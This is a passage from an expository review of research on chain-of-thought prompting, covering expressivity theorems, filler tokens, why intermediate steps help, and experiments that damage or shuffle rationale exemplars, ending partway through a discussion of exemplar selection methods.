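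All these proofs concern idealized transformers. Feng and colleagues and Merrill and Sabharwal let the number of bits used to store each value grow with the logarithm of the text's length. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues keep it constant, which is closer to real hardware. This makes models without steps even weaker, and on long enough inputs they can't tell whether the number of 1s is odd or even. But Li and colleagues' construction allows a different network for each input length. Merrill and Sabharwal's positive results assume that attention weights every token it selects equally, that a token can't attend to itself, and that normalization takes a modified form.

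### From possible to learned

A theorem of this kind proves that suitable weights exist or that none do. Even if they exist, training may not find them. Feng and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on their two kinds of math problem and on two standard programming exercises, one of which was to find the longest increasing subsequence of a list. Three-layer models that wrote out steps were nearly perfectly accurate on all four tasks, including systems of five equations whose solutions ran to about 500 tokens. Models that answered directly mostly stayed below 60%, even with five layers. But each model that wrote steps had learned from up to a million solutions generated by a program in one fixed format, whereas a few-shot prompt contains perhaps eight worked examples.

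The low scores for direct answering on GSM8K don't follow from the theorems, which concern problems that grow without limit. GSM8K problems take two to eight steps, and large language models have dozens of layers, so a model could in principle have enough depth to answer them directly.

Where a theorem does give a formula for a particular size, it can be very loose. *On Limitations of the Transformer Architecture* (2024) considers a single layer that has to apply a series of functions one after another, each on a domain of n items. The number of written steps must be at least of the order of

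$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{Hdp}}$$

where H is the number of attention heads, d the size of the hidden state and p the number of bits per number. For a layer with 100 heads, a hidden state of 10,000 numbers and 16 bits for each, this only reaches 1 when n is 16 million.

The theorems also do not explain why a particular prompt makes a model write useful steps. Feng and colleagues leave open both that question and why larger models benefit more.

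### Meaningless tokens

The depth argument implies that a row of dots is not as good as a written rationale, even though each dot also adds a pass through the network. The dots are the same whatever the model computes, so they carry no information from the network's top layer back to its bottom layer. Zhiyuan Li and colleagues give this as the reason dots did not help in Wei and colleagues' experiment.

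Dots do let a model do more work in parallel, though. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* demonstrates this with a puzzle called 3SUM. The model gets a list of two-digit codes and must decide whether any three of them add up to 00, adding each digit position separately and keeping only the last digit of each sum. For 01, 10, 73 and 27 the answer is yes, because 10, 73 and 27 add up to 00. One dot can hold the sum of the first two codes, another the sum of the first and third, and so on. The next layer can then check all the sums at the same time for a third code that brings the total to 00.

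The researchers trained a four-layer network with 34 million weights on the puzzle. It reached 100% accuracy with dots before the answer, but accuracy stayed low without them, even after five times as many training steps. The dots' advantage increased with the length of the list, up to 12 codes, the longest they tried. By one estimate, which the researchers themselves call unrealistic, even a network with 10 million weights could in theory handle lists of up to 10,000 codes without dots. Trained models can evidently fall far short of what is theoretically possible.

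The network had difficulty learning to use the dots. It succeeded when the training data also contained written-out solutions that split the work into independent parts. It did not learn to use them from solutions in which later steps depended on earlier ones, as in most human reasoning. Even with any polynomial number of dots, a transformer stays inside TC⁰, so the dots should not help with a long enough shuffle.

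This makes it more surprising that Claude Opus 4.5 and some other recent models gain from filler without special training. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (December 2025), Greenblatt tested direct answering on 907 fairly easy competition problems and a set of generated arithmetic expressions, with ten answer-only exemplars in each prompt. For the competition problems, the filler was a count from 1 to 300, and the repeat prompts gave the problem 5 times. For the arithmetic, the filler was a count from 1 to 100, and the repeat prompts gave the problem 10 times. The table gives accuracy in percent.

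| Model and task | Problem once | With filler | Problem repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, competition | 45.2 | 51.0 | 51.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, arithmetic | 46.8 | 58.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, competition | 47.1 or 46.1 | 53.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, arithmetic | 53.2 | 31.8 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o, competition | 19.2 | 18.4 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.2, competition | 27.0 | 29.1 | 31.0 |

(Gemini 3 Pro has two baselines on the competition problems because the comparisons used separate runs.)

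Repeating the problem was generally more reliable than adding filler, which badly lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score on arithmetic. Repetition may also help because the model can use the whole problem as it processes the second copy, whereas in the first copy it can interpret each word using only the words before it.

The kind of filler made little difference. Counting, dots and a passage of dummy Latin all brought Claude Opus 4.5 to 50% or 51% on the competition problems. A reader suggested that the model might be responding to a prompt that sounded more demanding, so Greenblatt tested a prompt that announced filler but contained none. Accuracy was 45.8%, almost the same as without filler, so the filler tokens must have caused the gain.

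Filler helps much less than real reasoning steps. When Claude Opus 4.5 could reason for up to 12,000 tokens, it solved 90.6% of the same problems, about 45 points more than when it answered immediately. Filler added 6 points. Greenblatt notes that the problems involve a lot of arithmetic, and that filler may help only with that part. Extra parallel computation therefore seems to explain a small part of this model's gain from reasoning, at least on these problems.

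### Facts that rarely appear together

A question such as "What is the climate of France's capital?" takes only two lookups, so lack of depth can't be the reason a model fails to answer it. Prystawski, Li and Goodman (2023), in *Why think step by step?*, propose a statistical reason. Articles about France mention Paris, and articles about Paris describe its climate, but few texts connect France directly with the climate of its capital. A model that first writes "The capital of France is Paris" can use two connections it has seen often.

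In general, suppose that A influences B and B influences C, and that A tells nothing more about C once B is known. Then

$$P(C \mid A) = \sum_{B} P(C \mid B)\,P(B \mid A)$$

A model trained on examples of A with B and of B with C can estimate both factors on the right side of the equation, even if it was never trained on an example of A with C.

The researchers prove that going through B reduces the error for a simple learner. This learner sees only neighbouring pairs from a chain of variables, and its training pulls every estimate somewhat towards a uniform guess. Suppose A, B and C are each yes or no, and each agrees with the one before it 90% of the time. If A is yes, the true probability that C is yes is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. The learner never sees A and C together, so its direct estimate is 0.5. If it has learned each link only halfway from 50% to 90%, as 70%, then going through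 B gives 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, which is still far from 0.82 but closer than 0.5.

To test the idea on transformers, Prystawski and colleagues built ten artificial worlds, each with 100 yes-or-no variables that influenced one another. They trained a small model on a million samples from each world. Most samples showed only a cluster of closely connected variables, and certain pairs of variables never appeared together. The model then had to estimate one variable in such a pair from the other, either directly or after generating values for other variables.

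Generating intermediate variables made the estimates clearly more accurate, even when the model chose the variables itself. Irrelevant variables didn't help. Intermediate variables also gave little or no benefit when the training samples contained nearly all the variables at once, or when they grouped variables that had little influence on one another. The model's direct estimates were already almost perfect for pairs of variables that often appeared together in training.

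Clustered data also made training more efficient. A model trained on nearly complete samples, which included the pairs in question, needed more than three times as much training to make direct estimates as good as those the clustered-data model made through intermediate variables.

By this argument, writing steps should help most when a question connects subjects that texts rarely discuss together, and little when the answer is a familiar association. Prystawski and colleagues say that the argument applies best to zero-shot chain-of-thought, where the model chooses the intermediate steps itself. It explains less about what rationale exemplars add.

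### Learning each stage from the exemplars

If a task consists of several stages, a rationale exemplar shows the input and output of each stage separately. Li, Papailiopoulos and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Chain-of-Thought*, calculated how much this helps when the task is entirely new to the model. Their main example has two stages:

$$s = (Wx)_+, \qquad y = v \cdot s$$

Here x is a list of d numbers, W is an unknown table of k rows and d columns, and the plus sign means that negative results become zero. The k results form s, which is shown only in exemplars that include a rationale. The second stage combines s into the answer y using k unknown weights v.

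The table W alone contains kd unknowns, and an answer-only exemplar provides one equation, so on the order of kd exemplars are needed. A rationale exemplar provides one equation for each row of W. Each row has d unknowns, so about d exemplars are enough for the first stage. About k are enough for the second, and both stages can use the same exemplars. With d = 20 and k = 10, the number of exemplars needed falls from the order of 200 to the order of 20.

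Yingcong Li and colleagues prove that a transformer can learn this way. At each stage, attention first filters the prompt to that stage's inputs and outputs. The model then fits a rule to them by gradient descent, as in the theories of plain in-context learning, applies the rule to the new question and writes the result. At stage ℓ of L, the error is at most ℓε/L, where ε is the error allowed in the final answer.

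They also trained small transformers on such tasks under three conditions. In the first, the exemplars had only answers. In the second, the exemplars included rationales, but the model answered directly. In the third, the exemplars included rationales and the model wrote the intermediate values before answering. Rationales reduced the number of exemplars needed even when the model answered directly. Writing the intermediate values helped further because the model had to compute only one stage at a time.

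The result for direct answering differs from what Wei and colleagues found with LaMDA, which gained almost nothing from rationales when it had to answer first. Unlike LaMDA, the small transformers had trained on prompts of exactly this kind. The artificial rationales were also ideal, since each gave the exact result of every stage in the same order.

Real prompts seldom contain enough exemplars to teach a new skill. Another experiment from the same study comes closer to ordinary few-shot prompting. The researchers built each task by choosing every stage from a small fixed set of operations, which the model could memorize during training. A single rationale exemplar was enough for the model to identify all the stages. With four options for each of six stages, a model that sees only answers would have to memorize all 4,096 combinations instead of 24 operations.

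More exemplars also make it clearer what kind of rationale to write. *Demystifying Chains, Trees, and Graphs of Thoughts* (2024) describes a theorem in which each step expresses a hidden intention. With N example rationales from the same context, the gap between the model's probability for a new rationale and the true probability shrinks at a rate of ρᴺ. If ρ were 0.5, eight exemplars would cut the gap to 0.4% of its initial size.

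### Familiar and unfamiliar steps

Rationale exemplars can also divide a task badly. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, derive a limit on the error ℓ(z) for a new prompt z whose exemplars have K steps:

$$\ell(z) \le \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} O\!\left(e^{L_k^2}\right)\, \sup_{z^{(k)} \in D_0^{(k)}} \ell\big(z^{(k)}\big)$$

The last factor is the model's largest error on training prompts that have reached the same step. L_k measures how sharply the error can change between those prompts and the new one. L_k is small if the exemplars make clear what the step is. For example, "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris" could mean either capitals or largest cities, so the right continuation for the USA is uncertain. "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" can't mean capitals, because neither city is one.

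L_k appears squared in an exponent, so small differences in it have large effects. Ignoring constants, three steps with L_k = 1 multiply the training error by about 8 in total, while one step with L_k = 3 multiplies it by about 8,100. A single unclear step can outweigh all the others. These figures are upper limits, and the actual error may be far lower.

Tong and colleagues tested the idea with Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model that they had trained to add six-digit numbers. The model now had to add seven-digit numbers. One set of exemplars split each problem into a six-digit addition, a one-digit addition and a multiplication by ten, all of which the model could already do. To add 1,234,567 and 7,654,321, for instance, it could add 123,456 and 765,432, multiply the result by ten and then add 7 + 1. The other set used intermediate steps that still required seven-digit addition.

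The familiar steps improved accuracy substantially. The unfamiliar ones led to lower accuracy than exemplars with no rationale, and accuracy fell further as the number of exemplars increased. But the comparison was uneven. The researchers had also trained the model on 500,000 examples of the familiar method, so practice with that format may explain part of the difference.

### When more steps make the error grow

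In *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, Takanami and Pehlevan (2026) calculate how the error changes with the number of steps. Their exemplars are answer-only pairs (x, y) with y = w · x, where w is a list of D unknown numbers. Chain-of-thought here means the model repeatedly writes an estimate of w, reads it back and improves it. The theory therefore covers the steps a model writes, not rationales in exemplars.

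The model learns one rule for improving an estimate during training, and it applies this rule at every step. After t steps the remaining error is

$$w - \hat w_t = \Big(I - \tfrac{1}{\alpha} A S\Big)^t w$$

A is the learned rule, S summarizes the inputs in the exemplars, I is the identity matrix, and α is the number of exemplars divided by D. Each step multiplies the error by the same matrix, which can shrink the error in some directions and enlarge it in others. Suppose the error is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, and each step halves the first and increases the second by 20%. The sum of the squared errors falls from 1.01 to 0.045 after three steps, then begins to rise.

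Whether this happens depends on the number of training tasks. Below a critical number, the learned rule is too inaccurate and the error eventually grows with further steps, so there is a best number of steps. This best number increases as the number of tasks approaches the critical number. Above the critical number, further steps keep reducing the error, and they reduce it faster with more exemplars. But if there are fewer exemplars than unknowns, the error levels off above zero. With unlimited training tasks, it settles at 1 − α, so half of the original squared error remains when there are half as many exemplars as unknowns.

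The formula for large numbers of steps agrees closely with Takanami and Pehlevan's simulations, but it relies on a technical condition they have not proved. Small attention models they trained without the theory's simplifications behaved in the same general way. In natural language, a model can change its approach from one step to the next, which the theory doesn't allow for.

### Too many rationales in training

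The share of training exemplars that include intermediate steps can affect how well a model later learns from exemplars that give only answers. In *To Think or Not to Think*, Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on artificial reasoning tasks. Each training sequence was a prompt with several exemplars, some with steps and some without, so that the models would learn to pick up new tasks from a prompt. Models trained on too many exemplars with steps did worse on new tasks when the test prompts had few or none of them, probably because they had little practice in working out a task from answers alone.

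Kothapalli and colleagues therefore developed CoT-Recipe, a method for controlling the mix. It increased accuracy on new tasks by up to 300%, even when the prompt contained no rationales. A 300% increase would take accuracy from 10% to 40%, for example. With pretrained Qwen2.5 models on symbolic reasoning tasks, the gains were up to 130%. Both figures are the largest relative gains, so typical improvements were smaller.

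## Which parts of a reasoned example matter

Several groups have tested whether a model learns how to solve a problem from the rationales in its exemplars. If it does, wrong rationales should make it solve problems wrongly. The groups damaged one part of the exemplars at a time and then gave the model ordinary test questions. Some of the damaged prompts worked nearly as well as the originals, while others worked no better than exemplars with no rationale.

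### Invalid reasoning

Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, started from Wei and colleagues' eight math exemplars. They kept the facts that each rationale takes from the question but rewrote the later steps into ones that made no sense as a solution. In other prompts, they scrambled the valid steps or replaced them with steps about something else. The table gives four versions of one exemplar, slightly shortened. The question is how many chocolates are left if Leah had 32, her sister had 42 and they ate 35.

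| Version | Rationale and answer |
|---|---|
| Valid | Leah had 32 and her sister 42. Together they had 32 + 42 = 74. They ate 35, so 74 − 35 = 39 were left. The answer is 39. |
| Invalid reasoning | Leah had 32 and her sister 42. So her sister had 42 − 32 = 10 more. They ate 35, and 10 + 35 = 45, so 45 − 6 = 39 were left. The answer is 39. |
| No coherence | After eating 32 + 42 = 74, they had 32 left. At first Leah had 74 − 35 = 39 and her sister 35. So together they had 42. The answer is 39. |
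| No relevance | Patricia will donate 19 inches of hair and keep 31. Her hair is 29 inches long. She needs 19 + 31 = 50, so it must grow 50 − 29 = 21 more. The answer is 21. |

The 6 in the invalid version comes from nowhere. Seven of the eight invalid math exemplars still end in the right answer.

To measure the damage, let S_A be the accuracy with answer-only exemplars and S′_R the accuracy with valid rationales, as before, and let S′_D be the accuracy with damaged ones. The share of the gain that survives is

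$$\frac{S'_D - S_A}{S'_R - S_A}$$

On 800 GSM8K questions, text-davinci-002 scored 15.4% when the exemplars gave only answers, 48.5% when they included valid rationales and 39.5% when the rationales were invalid. Invalid rationales therefore produced 73% of the gain that valid ones did. The share was 76% on Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that each require combining two or more facts. Boshi Wang and colleagues report a higher figure, 80% to 90%, because they divide the score with invalid rationales by the score with valid ones, without first subtracting the answer-only score from each.

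The loss of nine points on GSM8K is too large to be due to chance. The valid and invalid prompts led to different results on 196 questions, and the valid prompt was right on 134 of these. But the model didn't imitate the bad reasoning. With invalid exemplars, its steps were almost always sound when it reached a correct answer, and its mistakes were of the same kinds as with valid exemplars.

Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues (2023), in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains*, repeated the test on BIG-Bench Hard, 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They gave Codex three exemplars per task, with nonsensical steps but correct answers. One rationale included the step that if tomorrow is 11/12/2019, then today must be 11/12/2018. Average accuracy across the tasks was only slightly lower with invalid rationales than with valid ones, and higher than with answers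 alone. However, the results varied widely between tasks, and some of the invalid exemplars still contained useful guidance. For example, the exemplar on true-or-false expressions gives the correct order of operations before misapplying the rules.

Schaeffer and colleagues also found errors in the prompts that other researchers had been using for at least three of these tasks. One rationale changed −41 to −61 without explanation and then multiplied −61 by −3 to get 123, which is the right answer to the original problem but not to the multiplication as written. Nobody seems to have noticed the errors from the scores.

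### Relevance and coherence

The invalid exemplars still look like solutions to their questions. Boshi Wang and colleagues identify two properties that valid and invalid exemplars share. A rationale is relevant if it uses the numbers or names in the question and its wording is about what the question asks. It is coherent if no step depends on a later one. In each of the last two rows of the table above, the rationale lacks one of these properties. The next table gives accuracy on GSM8K, in percent, for four models.

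| Exemplars | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Valid rationales | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid reasoning | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| No coherence | 23.1 | 31.0 | 24.1 | 64.2 |
| No relevance | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

For the first three models, irrelevant rationales removed all or nearly all of the gain, and scrambled ones removed more than half of it. Invalid reasoning reduced the gain much less. Flan-PaLM's score hardly changed with any kind of damage. Its developers had trained it on step-by-step solutions to problems like these, so it may not have needed the exemplars to learn what to write.

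When the prompt contained irrelevant rationales, text-davinci-002 wrote irrelevant rationales too. In 15 of 20 outputs that the researchers read, it wrote about something other than the question, often cats and dogs or passengers and buses, which left it little chance of answering correctly.

The researchers also altered the numbers and the words separately. Numbers from outside the question lowered text-davinci-002's accuracy to 27.5%, while the right numbers in the wrong order lowered it only to 35.8%. The order of the sentences mattered more than their subject. Accuracy was 25.8% when the sentences were out of order and 32.8% when they described a different situation but kept the right numbers.

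### Answers that don't follow from the steps

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Automatic Chain of Thought Prompting in Large Language Models*, found much larger losses in a test that seems similar. They took a prompt with which text-davinci-002 scored 91.7% on MultiArith and shuffled one part at a time among the exemplars. Shuffling the questions lowered accuracy to 73.8%, shuffling the rationales lowered it to 43.8%, and shuffling the answers lowered it to 17.0%. The last figure is about half of what the model scored on MultiArith with answer-only exemplars.

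Each shuffle leaves only one of the connections between question, rationale and answer intact. Shuffling the questions did the least harm, and it keeps every rationale with its own answer. The other two shuffles separate them, so each exemplar works through a problem and then gives an unrelated number. A model that continues this pattern can solve the problem correctly and still give the wrong final answer.

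This explains most of the apparent conflict with the results for invalid reasoning. All eight of Boshi Wang and colleagues' invalid math rationales end with an absurd calculation that produces the stated answer, so the exemplars still show that the answer comes from the last step. Their scrambled rationales are an intermediate case, because the answer appears somewhere in the steps but often not at the end.

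The results for relevance are harder to reconcile. Shuffling the questions makes every rationale irrelevant to its question, yet about 69% of the gain remained on MultiArith, while none remained for the same model on GSM8K. The difference may be partly because MultiArith is much easier. Zhuosheng Zhang and colleagues also report only one score for each shuffle.

Wrong arithmetic in the examples can also lower accuracy a lot. Ye, Iyer and colleagues (2022), in *Complementary Explanations for Effective In-Context Learning*, changed numbers in the rationales and carried the errors through to the answer. Their version of the chocolate problem has 32 + 42 = 62 and 62 − 35 = 27. The steps are still relevant and in order, but the answer is wrong. They also tried leaving the intermediate result blank and removing all the words. The table gives percentage accuracy on GSM8K problems.

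| Exemplars | Original GPT-3 | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 7.5 | 11.0 | 26.5 |
| Complete rationales | 26.0 | 25.0 | 57.5 |
| Wrong numbers and answers | 17.0 | 10.0 | 16.5 |
| Intermediate result left blank | 21.0 | 12.5 | 29.5 |
| Equations only | 19.5 | 14.5 | 45.5 |

Text-davinci-002 did worse when the rationales contained wrong numbers than when there were no rationales, although the original GPT-3 kept half of its gain from rationales. But wrong letters in the exemplars barely affected text-davinci-002 on the last-letters task, where it scored 99.5%. The task's procedure is so simple that the words of the rationale are enough to convey it.

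A few wrong exemplars may not lower accuracy if the rest are right. When Zhuosheng Zhang and colleagues chose exemplars on varied topics for MultiArith, accuracy didn't drop significantly even when half the exemplars had wrong answers. In the experiments by Ye and colleagues, every exemplar was wrong.

### Symbols, patterns and text

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, divide a rationale into three components. Symbols are the things the model reasons about, such as numbers, dates or athletes. Patterns are the ways the symbols combine, such as equations. Text is everything else. They changed one component at a time, mainly with PaLM 62B. The table gives accuracy in percent on GSM8K and on judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

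| Exemplars | GSM8K | Sport |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 10.1 | 71.1 |
| Normal rationales | 27.4 | 93.7 |
| Placeholders for symbols | 25.7 | 92.1 |
| Wrong patterns | 24.4 | 46.0 |
| No patterns | 21.5 | 79.0 |
| Patterns only | 10.0 | 74.1 |
| Unusual word order | 23.2 | 68.3 |

For GSM8K, a set of math word problems, the researchers replaced the numbers in the worked examples with Greek letters, so that Shawn starts with α toys and gets β from each parent. The model then solved problems with real numbers almost as well as it did when the examples contained real numbers. The same letters appeared in each example's question and its reasoning, so the example remained correct and the change was milder than it looks.

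Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh tested exemplars with wrong patterns, such as the equation 5 + 3 = 7 or the wrong sport for an activity. Wrong equations had little effect in mathematics, but wrong sports lowered accuracy on the sport task to slightly below chance. Normal rationales for that task name the athlete's sport, then the activity's sport, and answer "yes" if they match. A wrong sport in the exemplars breaks this comparison, and the rationale gives no other way to reach the answer. In a word problem, by contrast, the question still makes it fairly clear what to calculate. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's general claim that correct patterns are "practically immaterial" therefore doesn't hold for all of their tasks.

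The unusual word order imitated Yoda's in *Star Wars*, as in "With 5 toys, Shawn started". It hurt performance on the sport task far more than on the math problems. One likely reason is that in a sentence like "A baseball player Bryce Harper is", the model must choose the sport before it has written the athlete's name, which would help it choose.

### Before or after the answer

A rationale can also follow the answer and explain it. In Wei and colleagues' tests with LaMDA, placing the rationale there removed its benefit on GSM8K. *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning* (Ye and Durrett, 2022) compared both positions on three tasks that involve reading rather than calculation. In one, an artificial task, the model reads a list of facts, such as who is a student and who spends time with whom, and answers a question that combines two of them.

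On this task, text-davinci-002 scored 72.0% with answers only, 86.9% with explanations before the answer and 81.1% with explanations after it. Explanations the model wrote after its answer could not have affected that answer, so the nine-point gain over answers only must have come from the explanations in the prompt. This is a narrow exception to Wei and colleagues' result, since on the other two tasks explanations after the answer left the model's accuracy within a point of the baseline, while explanations before it added about five or six points.

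The order of explanation and answer had different effects on the weaker models. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, text-davinci-001 scored 56.8% with answers only. Adding explanations after the answers raised its score to 59.4%, but putting them before the answers lowered it to 41.8%. On the artificial task, explaining first lowered the accuracy of OPT, an open model with 175 billion weights, from 40.5% to 29.6%.

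OPT's explanations suggest why. In a check on one set of exemplars, 77% were true to the text, but the model's answer followed from its explanation in only 47% of cases. OPT could often find relevant facts but not use them. Explaining after the answer is safer for such a model because a bad explanation can't change an answer already given.

### Short rationales and equations

Rationales can be shortened without reducing accuracy if the right parts are kept. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh kept the parts that their experiments had shown to matter and cut more than 20% of the tokens from their prompts. Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly.

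In the tables above, rationales that consist only of equations gave PaLM 62B no gain on GSM8K, but text-davinci-002 kept 61% of its gain with them. The two studies used different models and different kinds of equations. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh used a single expression for the whole problem, such as 5 + (2 × 2) = 9. Ye and colleagues used one equation per step, such as 32 + 42 = 74 followed by 74 − 35 = 39, so their exemplars led the model to write down each intermediate result.

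The results for blanks also suggest that intermediate results matter. When the total of 74 is left blank, the exemplar still contains all the words and both operations, but text-davinci-002 lost about 90% of its gain. It presumably followed the exemplars and left out its own intermediate results too, so it had to carry them internally within a single forward pass. The original GPT-3 lost much less, so this doesn't hold for every model.

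### Rationales written as code

A rationale can be a computer program. In *PAL*, Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022) gave Codex examples that pair each question with a short Python program. In one problem, Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each. The program stores the three numbers under names such as "bagel_cost", multiplies the number of bagels by their price, and subtracts the result from the money she had. The model writes a similar program for the new question, and a Python interpreter runs it to get the answer.

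This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 65.6% with ordinary rationales to 72.0%. The advantage was much greater when the researchers replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Accuracy then fell to 23.1% with ordinary rationales but only to 61.2% with programs. In 16 of 25 cases, the ordinary rationales were nearly identical for the small and large numbers, so the model usually chose the right steps but got the arithmetic wrong.

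Gao and colleagues then removed the interpreter and had the model write both the program and the answer. Accuracy on GSM8K dropped to 23.2%, hardly better than the 19.7% for answer-only exemplars. A likely reason is that the program lists the operations but not their results, so the model never writes that the bagels cost 15 dollars. Like the single long equation, such a program leaves all the calculation to the end.

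The choice of variable names also matters. Replacing meaningful names with ones like "a" and "b" lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 71.8% to 59.0%, below the 63.1% for ordinary rationales in the same comparison. Adding comments that explained each line raised it to 69.0%. The names make no difference to the interpreter, so the loss must come from the model writing worse programs when nothing in them connects a number to what it stands for.

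Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) independently developed almost the same method in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* and tested how much of the gain comes from exact arithmetic. Codex scored 63.1% on GSM8K with ordinary rationales, 65.4% when a calculator corrected the equations in them, and 71.6% with programs. The calculator accounts for about a quarter of the gain, but exact arithmetic may account for more, because the calculator could correct only equations in a form it recognized. Programs also raised GPT-4's score from 92.0% to 97.2%.

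Gao and colleagues found that ordinary rationales worked better than programs with text-davinci-001, which was weak at writing code. Chen and colleagues got useful programs with an instruction and no exemplars, so a model trained on enough code doesn't need examples of the format.

### Teaching or cueing

Exemplars may teach the model a procedure, or they may cue one it learned in training. Boshi Wang and colleagues favour the second explanation. They think exemplars mainly show that the output should proceed in ordered steps and stick to the question. In their view, the model fills in the reasoning from what it already knows, which is why it wrote valid solutions after reading invalid ones.

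The success of zero-shot chain-of-thought supports this view. The prompt "Let's think step by step" produced most of the gain for text-davinci-002 on GSM8K, even though it contains no procedure. The finding that damaged exemplars had little effect on Flan-PaLM's performance is also consistent with this view.

But models do copy what is in the rationales, including mistakes. Zhuosheng Zhang and colleagues asked text-davinci-002 how long a chef who had cooked 8 of 15 potatoes would need to cook the rest. The prompt included two very similar questions with rationales that the model had written earlier, both of which gave the time for the whole batch instead of the rest. The model repeated the mistake, but it answered correctly when the exemplars covered assorted topics. Of 128 questions that the model got wrong without exemplars, it still got 46.9% wrong with similar exemplars and 25.8% with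 random ones.

The difference may be that the potato exemplars both made the same mistake, while Boshi Wang and colleagues' invalid rationales each make a different one. One subtracts where it should add and another divides by a made-up number, so the only consistent thing to learn from them is the format. Experiments with answer-only exemplars fit this account, since random labels often did little harm but large models followed labels that were consistently flipped. None of the studies described here tested this explanation directly. A direct test would compare eight exemplars that share one error with eight that each contain a different one.

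Ye and colleagues found that models can also assemble a procedure from incomplete exemplars. On the last-letters task, they left the individual letters blank in some exemplars and the joining step blank in others. Text-davinci-001 scored 21.5% when every exemplar lacked the letters, 68.0% when every exemplar lacked the joining step, and 82.0% with a mixture, close to the 85.0% it scored with complete rationales. This looks like learning, although a supporter of the cueing view could reply that the model already knew how to take letters from words and only needed to be shown that it should write down each part.

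For school mathematics and large models, cueing explains more of the evidence. These tests don't show what happens on unfamiliar tasks, because models have seen many worked solutions to problems like those in GSM8K. Boshi Wang and colleagues make this point themselves and call for tests on tasks that models know less about. The small transformers described earlier did learn new multi-stage tasks from examples with rationales, but they had been trained specifically to do so.

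### Correct answers after invalid steps

A model's written steps can be wrong even when its answer is right. This is hard to measure in ordinary language because a program can't easily check each step. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a set of artificial word problems for which a program can identify every quantity and the others it depends on. They trained small models of 124 million weights each from scratch, so their results may not carry over to large commercial models.

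The first model trained only on valid solutions of up to 15 operations. On problems of that length, nearly all its correct answers came with valid steps. On problems of 23 operations, it answered 58.0% correctly, and 31.6% of those correct answers followed invalid steps. More than half of the invalid solutions had no errors of format or arithmetic but used the wrong quantities, which a reader could easily miss.

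A step fails the check if it uses the wrong quantity, even when the right one has the same value. Such coincidences are fairly common because iGSM has only 23 possible values, so some of the solutions marked invalid may be close to correct.

Puduppully and colleagues also damaged the solutions in the training data, much as others had damaged exemplars in prompts. They trained one model on problems paired with solutions to other problems. It never wrote a valid solution, but it still answered 81.7% of problems correctly at the lengths it had trained on. It succeeded mostly on short problems, which it could evidently solve without help from the steps. On problems with 15 operations, its accuracy was 19.9%, not far above the roughly 15% it would get by always answering zero.

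Milder damage, shuffling 10% of the tokens in the training solutions, had almost no effect on accuracy. The model scored 60.1% at 23 operations, slightly better than the model trained on clean solutions, but none of its written solutions passed the check. They probably still contained the numbers it needed, in an order that the model could use but the checking program could not. With 30% of the tokens shuffled, accuracy at 23 operations fell to 27.8%.

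## Choosing, ordering and counting examples with reasoning

After Wei and colleagues succeeded with eight hand-written exemplars, other researchers asked whether different problems would work better and whether a model could write the rationales itself. Once context windows could hold a hundred rationales, they also began to study how the number and order of exemplars affect accuracy.

### Choosing a handful

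Researchers tested the four methods below mainly on models from 2022 and 2023, so the gains are mostly of historical interest.

Auto-CoT, a method by Zhuosheng Zhang and colleagues, needs only a set of questions, without answers or solutions. A small network turns each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for questions with similar meanings. A clustering algorithm then sorts the questions into groups, one for each exemplar in the prompt, usually eight. The program goes through each group one question at a time, starting with the question closest to the centre. It adds "Let's think step by step" to the question and has the model write a rationale and an answer. It keeps the first question of at most 60 tokens whose rationale has at most five steps, without checking whether the answer is correct.

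Taking one question from each group limits the damage from wrong rationales. Without exemplars, text-davinci-002 got 21.3% of the MultiArith problems wrong overall, but 52.3% wrong in one of the eight groups. A prompt built this way includes only one question from that group. On ten tests, Auto-CoT matched or slightly beat hand-written exemplars, so its main benefit was to save the work of writing them.

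In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) chose as examples the training problems whose solutions had the most steps, counting each line as a step. Their eight GSM8K examples averaged 9.0 steps, compared with 3.4 in the hand-written set. If a dataset had no solutions, they wrote rationales for the longest questions. Longer solutions also make the prompt longer, so they compared eight nine-step problems with 24 three-step problems and found that the number of steps in each example mattered more than the total.

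The largest gain was 18 points, for Codex on a set of word problems called MathQA. But exemplars chosen at random from MathQA gave 11 of those points, so most of the gain came from using exemplars from the same dataset as the test.

Auto-CoT selects short rationales, while Fu and colleagues select long ones. This is probably because text-davinci-002 wrote Auto-CoT's rationales and often got the long ones wrong, whereas people wrote the rationales that Fu and colleagues took from GSM8K's training set.

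Diao, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Active Prompting with Chain-of-Thought for Large Language Models*, chose the problems that the model was least sure about. Their method, Active-Prompt, has the model answer each of up to 1,000 training questions ten times. It then measures uncertainty either by disagreement, the number of different answers h divided by the number of samples k, or by entropy:

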